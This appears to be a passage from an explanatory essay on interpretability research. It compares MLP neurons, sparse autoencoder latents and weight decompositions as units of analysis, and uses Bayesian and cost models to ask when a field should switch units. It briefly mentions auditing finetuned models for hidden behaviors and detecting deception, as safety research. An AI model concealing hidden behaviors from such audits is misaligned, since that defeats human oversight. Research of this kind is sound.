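In the same year, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the behavior of each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the descriptions (1.7%) accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activations.

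Both results depended on more than the neurons. GPT-4 had to notice a pattern, put it into words and use those words to predict the neuron's activations, so a neuron that responded to one clear pattern would score badly if GPT-4 failed at any of these steps. The small model that Bricken and colleagues studied may not have been typical of deeper ones. In earlier tests, Szegedy and colleagues had found neurons no easier to interpret than random directions, while Bau and colleagues had found them much easier.

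Latents also had an advantage that came from their filter, not their directions. In *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an early report on latents, each latent subtracts a constant and sets negative results to zero, which removes weak activations. The neurons in the comparison had no such filter. Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 on text about ships and up to 1 on hundreds of other subjects, which will confuse a rater who sees all of it. If we subtract 1 and set negative results to zero, the activation is 8 on ships and 0 elsewhere. The report therefore added comparisons to check whether neurons or random directions would do as well with the same filter.

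### Measuring in the wrong place

Arora and colleagues traced much of the neurons' poor record in circuit research to where researchers had measured them. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP computes the activations of 14,336 neurons. A matrix called the down projection then converts these into the 4,096 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream:

$$m = \sum_j h_j w_j$$

Here h_j is the activation of neuron j, w_j is the fixed list of weights through which it affects the output, and m is the output.

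Circuit researchers had often compared SAEs with the coordinates of m, which come after the down projection. This was easy to overlook because the word "neuron" had more than one meaning. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), for example, uses it for any single coordinate of a model's internal lists of numbers, not only for the hidden units of an MLP.

Suppose only one neuron is active, with activation 2 and output weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.8, 0.1). The output is (1.0, −0.6, 1.6, 0.2). One neuron produced all four numbers, but a researcher who looks at the output will count four parts. When many neurons are active, each output coordinate mixes contributions from all of them. There was never much reason to expect the output coordinates to be meaningful, because the output, unlike the activations, has no privileged basis.

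Arora and colleagues measured the difference with a test of grammar. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked the units by importance using 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked units as the circuit, and fixed the rest at their average values. They then tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. With the same model, task and ranking method, a circuit of output coordinates needed about 100 times as many units as a circuit of activations to reach the same faithfulness.

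### A better way to rank neurons

Circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by changing how they ranked the units.

Removing each neuron in turn would take too long, since Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 of them. Researchers instead estimate each neuron's importance from the slope, which is how fast the model's score changes as the neuron's activation changes. They multiply the slope by the difference in activation between two sentences, such as one with "secretaries" and one with "secretary". But the slope at one point can give a poor estimate, because the model's functions are curved. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slopes at several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which takes ten backward passes through the model. The results can still be noisy in deep models.

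Their alternative, called RelP, replaces each curved function with a straight line that gives the same output for the current input. Llama's neurons use a function called SiLU, which multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that rises with x. If x is −1.28, σ(x) is about 0.218 and the result is about −0.28. The curve is at its lowest point there, so its slope is zero, and an estimate based on that slope would give x a contribution of zero. RelP holds σ(x) fixed at 0.218, so SiLU just multiplies x by that number. The estimated contribution is then −1.28 × 0.218 = −0.28, which matches SiLU's actual output.

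RelP treats attention and normalization similarly and needs only one backward pass. The simplified functions affect only the ranking, since Arora and colleagues tested the circuits on the original model. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. RelP also helped SAEs trained on MLP outputs a little, but not those trained on the residual stream. So neurons did not catch up merely because the better method was used only on them.

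Neurons tied with SAEs on a narrow set of grammar tasks, but a small circuit may still be hard to read. To test readability, Arora and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, as Lindsey and colleagues had done with Claude. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found using a transcoder, including "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the activations of the whole group changed the model's top answer as expected.

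Selecting 23 neurons by hand makes this circuit look tidier than it is. Arora and colleagues say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their result for a single neuron in the "say a capital" group is more convincing. Changing its activation switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

### Another look at the car circuit

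In October 2026 Nick Cammarata challenged the older evidence in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that he and others had misread what they saw. He had found the car circuit with Chris Olah in 2019 and later started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically.

If InceptionV1 stored the car among the dog neurons to save space, some later neuron should read it back out, but Cammarata says none does. He thinks the circuit shows ordinary generalization, in which later neurons build on earlier ones. He never saw another circuit like it and knows of no other published example.

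Cammarata also blames the network's architecture for its confusing last layer, where he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons. When he applied later architectural improvements without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Under superposition, a network short of neurons should combine unrelated things, but the neurons in his small networks stood for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

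This seems to conflict with the Sparse Transformer experiment, in which compressing a layer produced polysemantic neurons. But the smaller layer had to reproduce all the distinctions in the larger one's output. When Cammarata trained small networks from scratch, they could drop distinctions that mattered less, so both results may be right.

For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. A neuron in a modern MLP multiplies two numbers, one of which has passed through SiLU. If the SiLU output is 1.8, the activation is 5.4 when the other number is 3 and −5.4 when it is −3. The change of sign makes the neuron push the output in the opposite direction. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

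The 90% figure depends on whether one counts poles or whole neurons. A neuron that is positive for chess and negative for cooking would count as two clean poles, but someone counting whole neurons might call it polysemantic. Cammarata also says the figure depends on how far into the weak activations one looks. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic*, but its weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. He considers the exact number unimportant but kept it because early reviewers wanted at least a rough figure.

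His explanation for most of the remaining mixtures is harder to test. He proposes that neurons begin with one meaning and expand to related ones, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". But with enough intermediate steps, a person can connect almost any two things. Even the cat faces and car fronts could be linked this way, since both have two bright round shapes above a mouth or a grille.

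Researchers can test the idea by watching neurons during training. If it is right, "diy" should appear before "do it yourself". Cammarata reports that neurons grow this way wherever he has looked. Researchers could add a control by mixing responses from different neurons and asking raters to connect them. If raters found links in the mixed sets as often as in the real ones, the links in the real sets would not be evidence that neurons grow this way.

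### Goodfire's tests

In November, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire followed his essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It started from three ways neurons could have turned out to be a bad unit. They might rarely have identifiable roles of their own, they might respond strongly to too wide a range of things, or their activations might be impossible to predict from a description.

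They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

Tigges and colleagues call this effect modest, but a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute. On the invented curve used earlier to convert loss into compute, raising a loss of 2.0 by 2.9% is equivalent to cutting training compute to about a third. Still, removing more than 90% of these activations did surprisingly little damage.

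The team looked for a neuron's roles by tracing which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, then grouping similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others. This method tests whether a neuron does the same job for all its inputs, rather than whether those inputs look alike.

The change is reasonable, because inputs can look unrelated when the calculation is simple. A network can multiply x and y using

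$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

For x = 3 and y = 5, this gives (64 − 4) ÷ 4 = 15. A neuron that tracks x + y responds when either number is large. A researcher who changed one number at a time might report that the neuron has two functions, even though it only tracks their sum. Someone still has to decide which cases are similar enough to share a mode, so this definition needs a control too. Tigges and colleagues included random directions as a baseline.

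Next, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Given the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because the description "baseball" would distinguish sports reports from most random text even if the neuron responded only to pitchers.

The simulation test was stricter. The team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage to the model's predictions. That is better evidence than a plausible label because the predicted values had to work inside the model. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

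Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions of neurons are also most precise in those ranges. The remaining 94% of activations matter little on average, but could still matter for behavior too rare to affect the average. They also acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

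### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) answer three objections to using neurons as the unit of analysis: that one neuron responds to unrelated things, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They look at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream.

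For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", though the topics seem otherwise unrelated. The neuron's automatically generated description, based on what activates it, doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

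Part of this consistency is built into the architecture. An MLP neuron always adds its activation multiplied by the same list of weights, so it can't push toward "John" in one sentence and toward an unrelated list of words in the next, except by changing sign. But nothing in the architecture makes that fixed list stand for only one concept, so the 1% figure is a real finding. The first objection still partly holds, because the "John" neuron has one output but several kinds of input, and a researcher who wants to know why it became active has to explain each of them.

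On the third objection, Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A person can therefore interpret the individual neurons even though no single one holds the fact.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than a classifier trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in finetuned models. SAE latents had also done worse than trained classifiers, but neurons give a similar result without the added work of training a second network.

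Research tools are also changing. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models' internal units, announced in November on its blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026), that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

### Larger models need more neurons

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

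Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew from about 37,000 to 1.3 million, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The same thing happened in all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token instead of choosing among experts:

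| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's model also looks less sparse when the count of active neurons includes its shared expert, which processes every token and which Goodfire left untouched. By that count, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, while ranking all active neurons together would require keeping 12%.

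The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends only medical text to one expert, the neurons there can respond only to medical text, because they receive nothing else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those two models therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on the token's identity.

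A rising number of neurons does not show that the neuron is the wrong unit. A larger model may do more with each token, and a list of SAE latents would also have to grow to keep the loss equally low. The 286,000 neurons also support everything the model predicts about the next token, whereas one grammatical choice took about 200. But nobody can explain a prediction by reading 286,000 descriptions, even accurate ones, so researchers would need larger units made of neurons.

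Shilov and colleagues looked for such units in Llama-3.1-8B by searching ten million prompts for neurons that were repeatedly important together. They then tested groups of up to 128 neurons on new prompts. For 10.3% of the prompts, some group could explain the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. A single group could explain at least 12 layers for only 3.3% of the prompts. Most groups did simple things such as completing common phrases or suppressing a particular word. Only 3.7% of the groups they classified were involved in retrieving information or computing something.

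Shilov and colleagues point out that their method probably missed some groups of neurons. For instance, it looked only at the last token of each prompt, so it could not find neurons that work together across several words. Their result is therefore a lower limit on how much small groups of neurons can explain. This limitation also means that the evidence for neurons as the unit of analysis is strongest for the simplest behavior, while researchers often care most about complicated behavior such as deception.

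testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a related objection to Goodfire's work. The post argues that the choice of test passages matters a great deal, because people want interpretability to warn them about unexpected behavior. It suggests testing descriptions on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. An explanation should also predict the model's behavior better than someone could by just reading the prompt. A description such as "responds to requests about explosives" may be accurate but add nothing for a reader who can already see the request.

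### Telling a bad unit from a bad instrument

The history of neurons suggests six checks to make before abandoning a unit:

| Check | Suggests a bad instrument | Suggests a bad unit |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the unit where it is defined | The problem shrinks or disappears | The problem stays the same |
| Give the old and new units the same filters and ranking methods | The old unit catches up | The new unit keeps its lead |
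| Repeat the failed test on the same system with better tools | The old unit improves much more than random units do | The old unit still does no better than random ones |
| Return to the examples that first raised doubts | They have simpler explanations, and few others turn up | Many more turn up, and other parts of the system use them as the theory predicts |
| Keep one unit while removing its group, as well as removing it alone | The unit works by itself, and redundancy had hidden its effect | The unit does nothing useful without the others |
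| Try new inputs and weaker responses | A better description fits them too | No short description fits them |

Neurons did well on the first two checks when Arora and colleagues tested them on grammar. Cammarata's account of the car circuit is relevant to the fourth check, but the lack of a second published example is weak evidence if few people looked for one after the field moved to SAEs.

The result of the fifth check depends on the neuron. Removing any one of the six neurons that help Llama choose a word after "an" changed almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues then removed all six and restored a single neuron in layer 14. The distance between the model's predictions and its normal ones fell from 4.56 to 0.68, compared with 0.06 when all six were present. That neuron does much of the job by itself, but its importance doesn't show when only it is removed. In a group that copies names from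 earlier text, removing one neuron disrupted the predictions. For facts, researchers usually have to change many neurons together, so a group is a better unit. The sixth check remains open until someone tests the descriptions on the unusual inputs that testingthewaters listed.

The third check is harder to apply because the early and recent studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing their figures can't show how much each change contributed to the improvement. OpenAI's 1.7% came from GPT-2, with GPT-4 writing the descriptions. Cammarata's 90% came from a much newer model, with better tools and a looser standard for what counts as understood. Cammarata partly separated the effects of these changes for image models when he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture. Its last layers were still messy, but he could make sense of the least legible neurons he found, so both better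 tools and a better architecture helped.

For language models, researchers could apply the 2023 method to Qwen3-32B and the 2026 methods to GPT-2, with the same standard for success and random directions as a control. If GPT-2's neurons were also readable, the problem was the early tools. If only Qwen's neurons were readable, researchers in 2023 were right about the neurons they had, and wrong only if they expected the same of every later model.

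## Weighing the signs and deciding whether to switch

Usually, some of these checks will count against the unit and others will support it, and several of the unfavorable results may come from the same fault. Bayes' rule can combine the results by multiplying the odds that the unit is wrong by the likelihood ratio of each sign.

### Signs that share a cause

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Before seeing any signs, a researcher puts the odds that the unit is wrong at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Three signs then appear. Each turns up in 60% of programs with a wrong unit and 20% of programs with a sound one, so it is three times likelier if the unit is wrong (a likelihood ratio of 3). If the signs are independent, the odds become

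$$\frac{1}{4} \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 6.75$$

which is a probability of 6.75 ÷ 7.75, or about 87%.

Suppose instead that the three signs have one common cause, such as a noisy measuring tool, and always appear together. Then the second and third add no information, and the odds are only 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

Most real cases are less extreme. Suppose one tool in ten is noisy, whether or not the unit is sound, and a noisy tool always produces all three signs. With a good tool the signs are independent, and each appears in five of nine programs with a wrong unit and one of nine with a sound unit. (These figures keep the overall rates at 60% and 20%.)

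| What the researcher knows | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the unit is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No signs yet | 1 | 20% |
| Three independent signs | 27 | 87% |
| Three signs that always appear together | 3 | 43% |
| Three signs, and one tool in ten is noisy | 2.5 | 39% |
| The same, after a control shows that the tool is good | 125 | 97% |

If the tool may be noisy, the three signs together are slightly weaker evidence of a wrong unit than one sign alone, because a noisy tool also produces runs of bad results. The three signs raise the probability that the tool is noisy from 10% to 76%. If a control confirms that it is noisy, the probability of a wrong unit returns to 20%. The researcher should test the tool before using it to look for a fourth sign.

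Three faults in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also share a cause, the pressure for sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between random seeds to the hard limit on how many latents can be active. Two designs with that limit were about equally unstable, and JumpReLU, which has no such limit, was more stable. The pressure for sparsity also explains why the latent for words that start with L ignores "lion", and why a large SAE may learn "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square". Citing all three faults as separate reasons to doubt that networks have features counts one cause three times, though anyone who wants to use the latents still has to deal with all three.

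Checks that the unit passes are also evidence. In the example, a sign is absent from 40% of programs with a wrong unit and 80% of those with a sound one, so each absence halves the odds that the unit is wrong. If a researcher runs ten independent checks and the unit fails three, the three failures multiply the starting odds of 1/4 by 27 and the seven passes divide them by 128, which gives a probability of about 5%. If a critic reported only the three failures, the probability would appear to be about 87%.

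### Programs that survived the same signs

The least reliable number in this calculation is the likelihood ratio. To estimate it, researchers would need to know how often each sign appears in programs that turn out well, and the historical record is a poor source for this. People remember the classical gene and the candidate genes for depression because those units failed. When a program succeeds, its early anomalies are mentioned only in footnotes or student exercises.

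Suppose 20 of 100 programs have the wrong unit. At the rates in the example, a sign appears in 12 of those 20 and in 16 of the other 80, so 16 of the 28 programs that show it have a sound unit. A historian who studies only the failures misses those 16, finds the sign in most of the programs studied, and concludes that it is a good warning.

Mendelian genetics showed several of these signs in its first decade. In 1905 the French biologist Lucien Cuénot reported that he could not breed a pure line of yellow mice and that crosses between yellow mice produced too few yellow young. A larger count in 1910 found about two yellow young for every one of another color, where Mendel's rules predicted three. In the same period William Bateson, Edith Saunders and Reginald Punnett found that flower color and pollen shape in sweet peas tended to be inherited together, though under Mendel's rules they should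 have separated freely. Mendelians often dealt with awkward results by adding factors, as they then called genes. In 1909 Thomas Hunt Morgan complained that when one factor failed to explain the facts they invoked two, and when two failed they invoked three.

Within a few years Morgan was leading the program he had criticized. William Castle and Clarence Little had explained the two-to-one ratio in yellow mice by proposing that embryos with two copies of the yellow version die. When both parents are yellow, one in four embryos would die, leaving two yellow mice for every one of another color. Yellow pairs should therefore have smaller litters, and the pregnant females should carry dead embryos. Researchers found both. Morgan explained results like those in sweet peas by placing the two factors on the same chromosome, and Sturtevant used that idea to draw the first map of a chromosome. Benzer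 later showed that the gene has parts, but discrete inherited factors had been the right thing to study.

Anyone who counted signs in 1909 might have given up a good unit. Historians could test how reliable the signs are by picking programs without regard to how they ended, such as every program one agency funded in a given year, and having readers who don't know the outcomes record the signs. No one has done this yet, so a ratio of three could easily be too high. If the true ratio is 1.5, three independent signs raise the probability from 20% to only 46%.

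### Why fields act late

A field may not act on the signs even when they are good. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who worked on AxBench, says this happened with SAEs. By his account, people treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing from May 2024 to March 2025, when Google DeepMind's team announced that it was making SAEs a lower priority. He warned publicly in August 2024 that this convergence seemed premature, because SAEs had no record of successes that justified neglecting other methods. He says most negative evaluations had little effect until influential insiders began to share the doubts. Opinion then swung so abruptly that some people gave up on interpretability altogether, which he considers just as irrational.

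Potts has a stake here because he develops rival methods and helped run one of the evaluations. Many of the strongest negative results, including AxBench, came out only in 2025, so the field may have been months late rather than years.

There is also good reason to give insiders' negative results more weight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival group would have an 80% chance of publishing a negative result if SAEs were bad and a 40% chance if they were fine, while a group that builds SAEs would have chances of 40% and 5%. The likelihood ratio is then 2 for the rival's result and 8 for the insider's. Three independent negative results from rivals would have a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, the same as the insider's, so it would be unreasonable to ignore them even though it is reasonable to discount one.

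Potts thinks benchmarks would help, because an outsider with an odd idea can get a hearing by scoring well. Without them, he says, popular groups get attention whatever they do. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, make the best case for the other side. They argue that a young field doesn't yet know which hypotheses to compare. A physicist in the 1800s who listed explanations for the sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics, so no measurement could have picked the right answer from the list. They also warn that researchers often measure something rigorously without knowing whether it tracks what they care about. In their own work on SAEs, summary statistics made one training method look promising, until they looked at the features and found that it wasn't.

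They propose looking for patterns too complex to be noise or a product of the instrument, rather than relying on early metrics. Robert Hooke, for example, didn't need error bars when he saw cells through a microscope. But they add that a pattern can come from another source. One method for explaining image classifiers produces striking pictures that mostly copy the original photograph. SAEs had a similar problem. Heap and colleagues found order in latents from random networks, but much of it probably came from the text, and looking closely at examples would not have revealed this. A field can still explore freely while running controls, which don't require agreement on what counts as success.

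### The costs of staying and switching

A probability doesn't settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let p be the probability that the unit is wrong. Staying with a wrong unit wastes L years of a team's work, leaving a sound one forfeits G years, and any switch takes S years of retraining and building new tools. If the new unit works whenever the old one is wrong, staying costs pL on average and switching costs S + (1 − p)G. The team should switch if

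$$p > \frac{S + G}{L + G}$$

With L = 6, G = 4 and S = 2, the threshold is 60%, so the team should switch after three independent signs (87%) and stay after three that always appear together (43%).

The team can also work out how much time a control would save. When the probability that the unit is wrong is 39% because the tool may be noisy, staying loses an average of 0.39 × 6, or about 2.3 years. If the team tests the tool first, there is a 24% chance that the tool is good, and the team then switches and loses an average of 2.1 years. Otherwise it stays and loses an average of 1.2 years. The overall average loss is 1.4 years, so the control is worth doing if it takes less than about 0.9 years.

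People in the same field have different thresholds. A new student has nothing to retrain, so S is close to zero and the threshold falls to 40%. At the same estimate of 43%, the student should work on the new unit while the established team stays with the old one. This gap was wide for SAEs. Potts estimates that the computing time to train Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, would cost $210,000 to $350,000. That money has already been spent and shouldn't affect the decision, but having the collection does make it cheaper to continue with SAEs.

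### How to divide a field between rivals

Unlike a single researcher, a whole field can keep its current unit of analysis and switch to another at the same time. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) begins with the phlogiston theory of burning, which nearly every European chemist favored thirty years before it was abandoned in 1804. If all chemists had weighed the evidence the same way, they would all have changed sides on the same day, and until then nobody would have developed the alternative.

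In a simple version of Kitcher's model, exactly one of two programs is on the right track. Program i is right with probability pᵢ, and n people working on it will succeed with probability

$$P_i(n) = p_i\,(1 - e^{-kn})$$

where k measures how much each person contributes. Each additional person helps less than the one before. To make success as likely as possible, a field of N people should assign

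$$n_1 = \frac{N}{2} + \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{2k}$$

of them to program 1 and the rest to program 2. If the formula gives more than N, everyone should work on program 1. The table uses N = 100, k = 0.05 and the probabilities from the first example, and it assumes that the rival unit is right whenever the current one is wrong.

| Probability that the current unit is wrong | Best split (current and rival) | Chance of success with this split | Chance if everyone picks the favorite |
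|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 and 36 | 93% | 79% |
| 43% | 53 and 47 | 92% | 57% |
| 87% | 31 and 69 | 94% | 87% |

Even before any sign appears, about a third of the field should be working on the rival. If 99 people already work on the current unit, a hundredth adds only 0.03 percentage points to the chance of success, while the first person on the rival adds about one point. But with these values, a field of fewer than about 28 people should all work on the current unit if the rival has only a 20% chance of being right.

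Scientists who each choose the program most likely to be right will all choose the favorite. Ambition can spread them out, because someone who wants credit can do better with a larger share of a less likely success. If the members of a successful program are equally likely to get the credit, then at 20% the field settles at 93 people on the current unit and 7 on the rival, with an 85% chance of success. That is better than if everyone chose the favorite, but worse than the best split.

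Science customarily gives the credit to whoever succeeds first. Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that this custom allocates effort especially well when a second success adds little. That condition fits a race to find the structure of a molecule better than it fits a choice between units of analysis, because neurons might suit one purpose and latents another, and knowing both would be valuable.

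These models have drawn serious criticism. According to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a description of Michael Weisberg's research, he and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly weakening two key assumptions changes the models' behavior qualitatively. The models assume that a scientist knows how many people work on each program and how likely each program is to succeed, which nobody in interpretability knows. Weisberg and Muldoon instead modeled scientists exploring an unknown landscape. But Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, found errors in that work and argued that it had not shown a benefit from dividing the labor either. Hannah Rubin and Mike Schneider object that models of the priority rule leave out how communities actually assign credit, and that this affects the conclusions. If a famous group gets the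 credit for whatever it works on, as Potts suspects, ambitious researchers will be drawn to the programs that are already crowded.

The exact splits in the table are therefore not very reliable. The case for keeping some people on a rival program depends on a weaker assumption, that the hundredth person on one program adds much less than the first person on another.

### Taking apart the weights

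Interpretability researchers who doubt that SAE latents are the right unit of analysis have more than one alternative. Some went back to neurons in 2026. Others switched from decomposing activations, which change with every input, to decomposing the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, researchers should look for them there. An SAE or a transcoder is also a separate network with a different design, so it can learn computations that the original doesn't use. Parts made from the original weights can't differ in this way, because they add up to the model itself.

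Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the most developed method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each part measures how strongly its input points along V and writes a proportional amount along U. For example, one matrix can be split in two ways:

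$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (3, −3), the matrix returns (3, −3). The split into three needs two of its parts to produce this, and the split into two needs only one. For the input (3, 3), if we count the parts that do something, the split into three uses all three and the split into two again uses only one. If the network only ever receives inputs like these, the split into two is the better description, and VPD's training favors that split because it rewards using few parts on each input.

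A second network estimates which parts matter for each token. VPD requires the model's output to stay the same when any combination of the other parts is fully or partly removed. Suppose one part raises the score of a word by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a less strict method could classify both as unimportant. VPD classifies both as important because removing either one alone would change the score. During training, an algorithm searches for the combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal changes the output most.

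This rule also excludes decompositions that have a separate part for every training text, which could reproduce the model perfectly without describing how it works. Such a decomposition fails when other texts' parts are partly switched on, because those parts interfere with the answer.

An earlier version, described in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), used random combinations instead of the most damaging ones. It recovered known mechanisms in toy models, so the approach has passed some positive controls.

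Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 parts, but the decomposition used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 per token. When they varied the limit from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 parts stayed in regular use, whereas the number of transcoder latents grew almost in step with the limit. By this measure, VPD avoids the splitting that affects SAEs.

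VPD also handles attention better than most methods do. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads, like neurons, often do several unrelated things. In the small model, several heads in one layer attended to the most recent tokens. VPD traced this behavior to one part of the query weights and one part of the key weights, both spread over the heads. Removing that query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query parts had little effect. The single head was therefore the wrong unit for studying this behavior.

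### Whether the new unit does better

VPD has some of the same warning signs as SAEs. The average cosine similarity between each part and its closest match in a run with another seed was about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for standard transcoders. But transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, scored 0.44, so the training objective may explain much of the difference. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, no single run gives the definitive list of the network's mechanisms.

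The low similarity also weakens one of their results. They report that only 2.7% of parts had more than one close match in a run with eight times the limit, versus 57% of transcoder latents in a similar comparison, and take this as evidence against splitting. But parts rarely have even one close match in another run, so few could have more than one. The steady count of parts in use is better evidence against splitting.

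VPD's decomposition meets the requirement about damaging combinations only when the search for them is short. The difference between the model's predictions and the original ones rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination to 40.2 after 320 steps. Removing certain combinations of parts that VPD labels unimportant can therefore change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues think a decomposition doesn't need to survive every attack, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

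Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one part by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but a small set of weights trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. When trained on only ten examples, the weights had fewer side effects than the hand edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked a favorable case.

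In a forum post also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They decomposed one matrix in each of three larger models. They then gave a language model four examples that activated a part and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

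| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder, treated as a decomposition of weights | 54% | 29% | 60% |

Cao and colleagues' method ties each part of the weights to a feature of the activations and trains it to reproduce the matrix's output directly. VPD learns partly from the model's final output, which is a weaker training signal in a deep network. Cao and colleagues were testing a rival method, and people who know VPD well might tune it better. But VPD stayed near chance on the two larger models even when they tried giving it a training signal like their own and filtering out faint activations. The transcoder's success also makes it harder to choose between the two units, because Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is mathematically a special case of parameter decomposition.

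Any learned list of parts may reflect the training objective more than the model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid this problem by studying single weights, which require no decomposition. They looked for a short rule for when each weight matters and tested it on new text. In two models trained to have few nonzero weights, 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% of weights in two ordinary models. Single weights are therefore a poor unit for ordinary models, which is why other researchers decompose those models.

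### Choosing the trigger in advance

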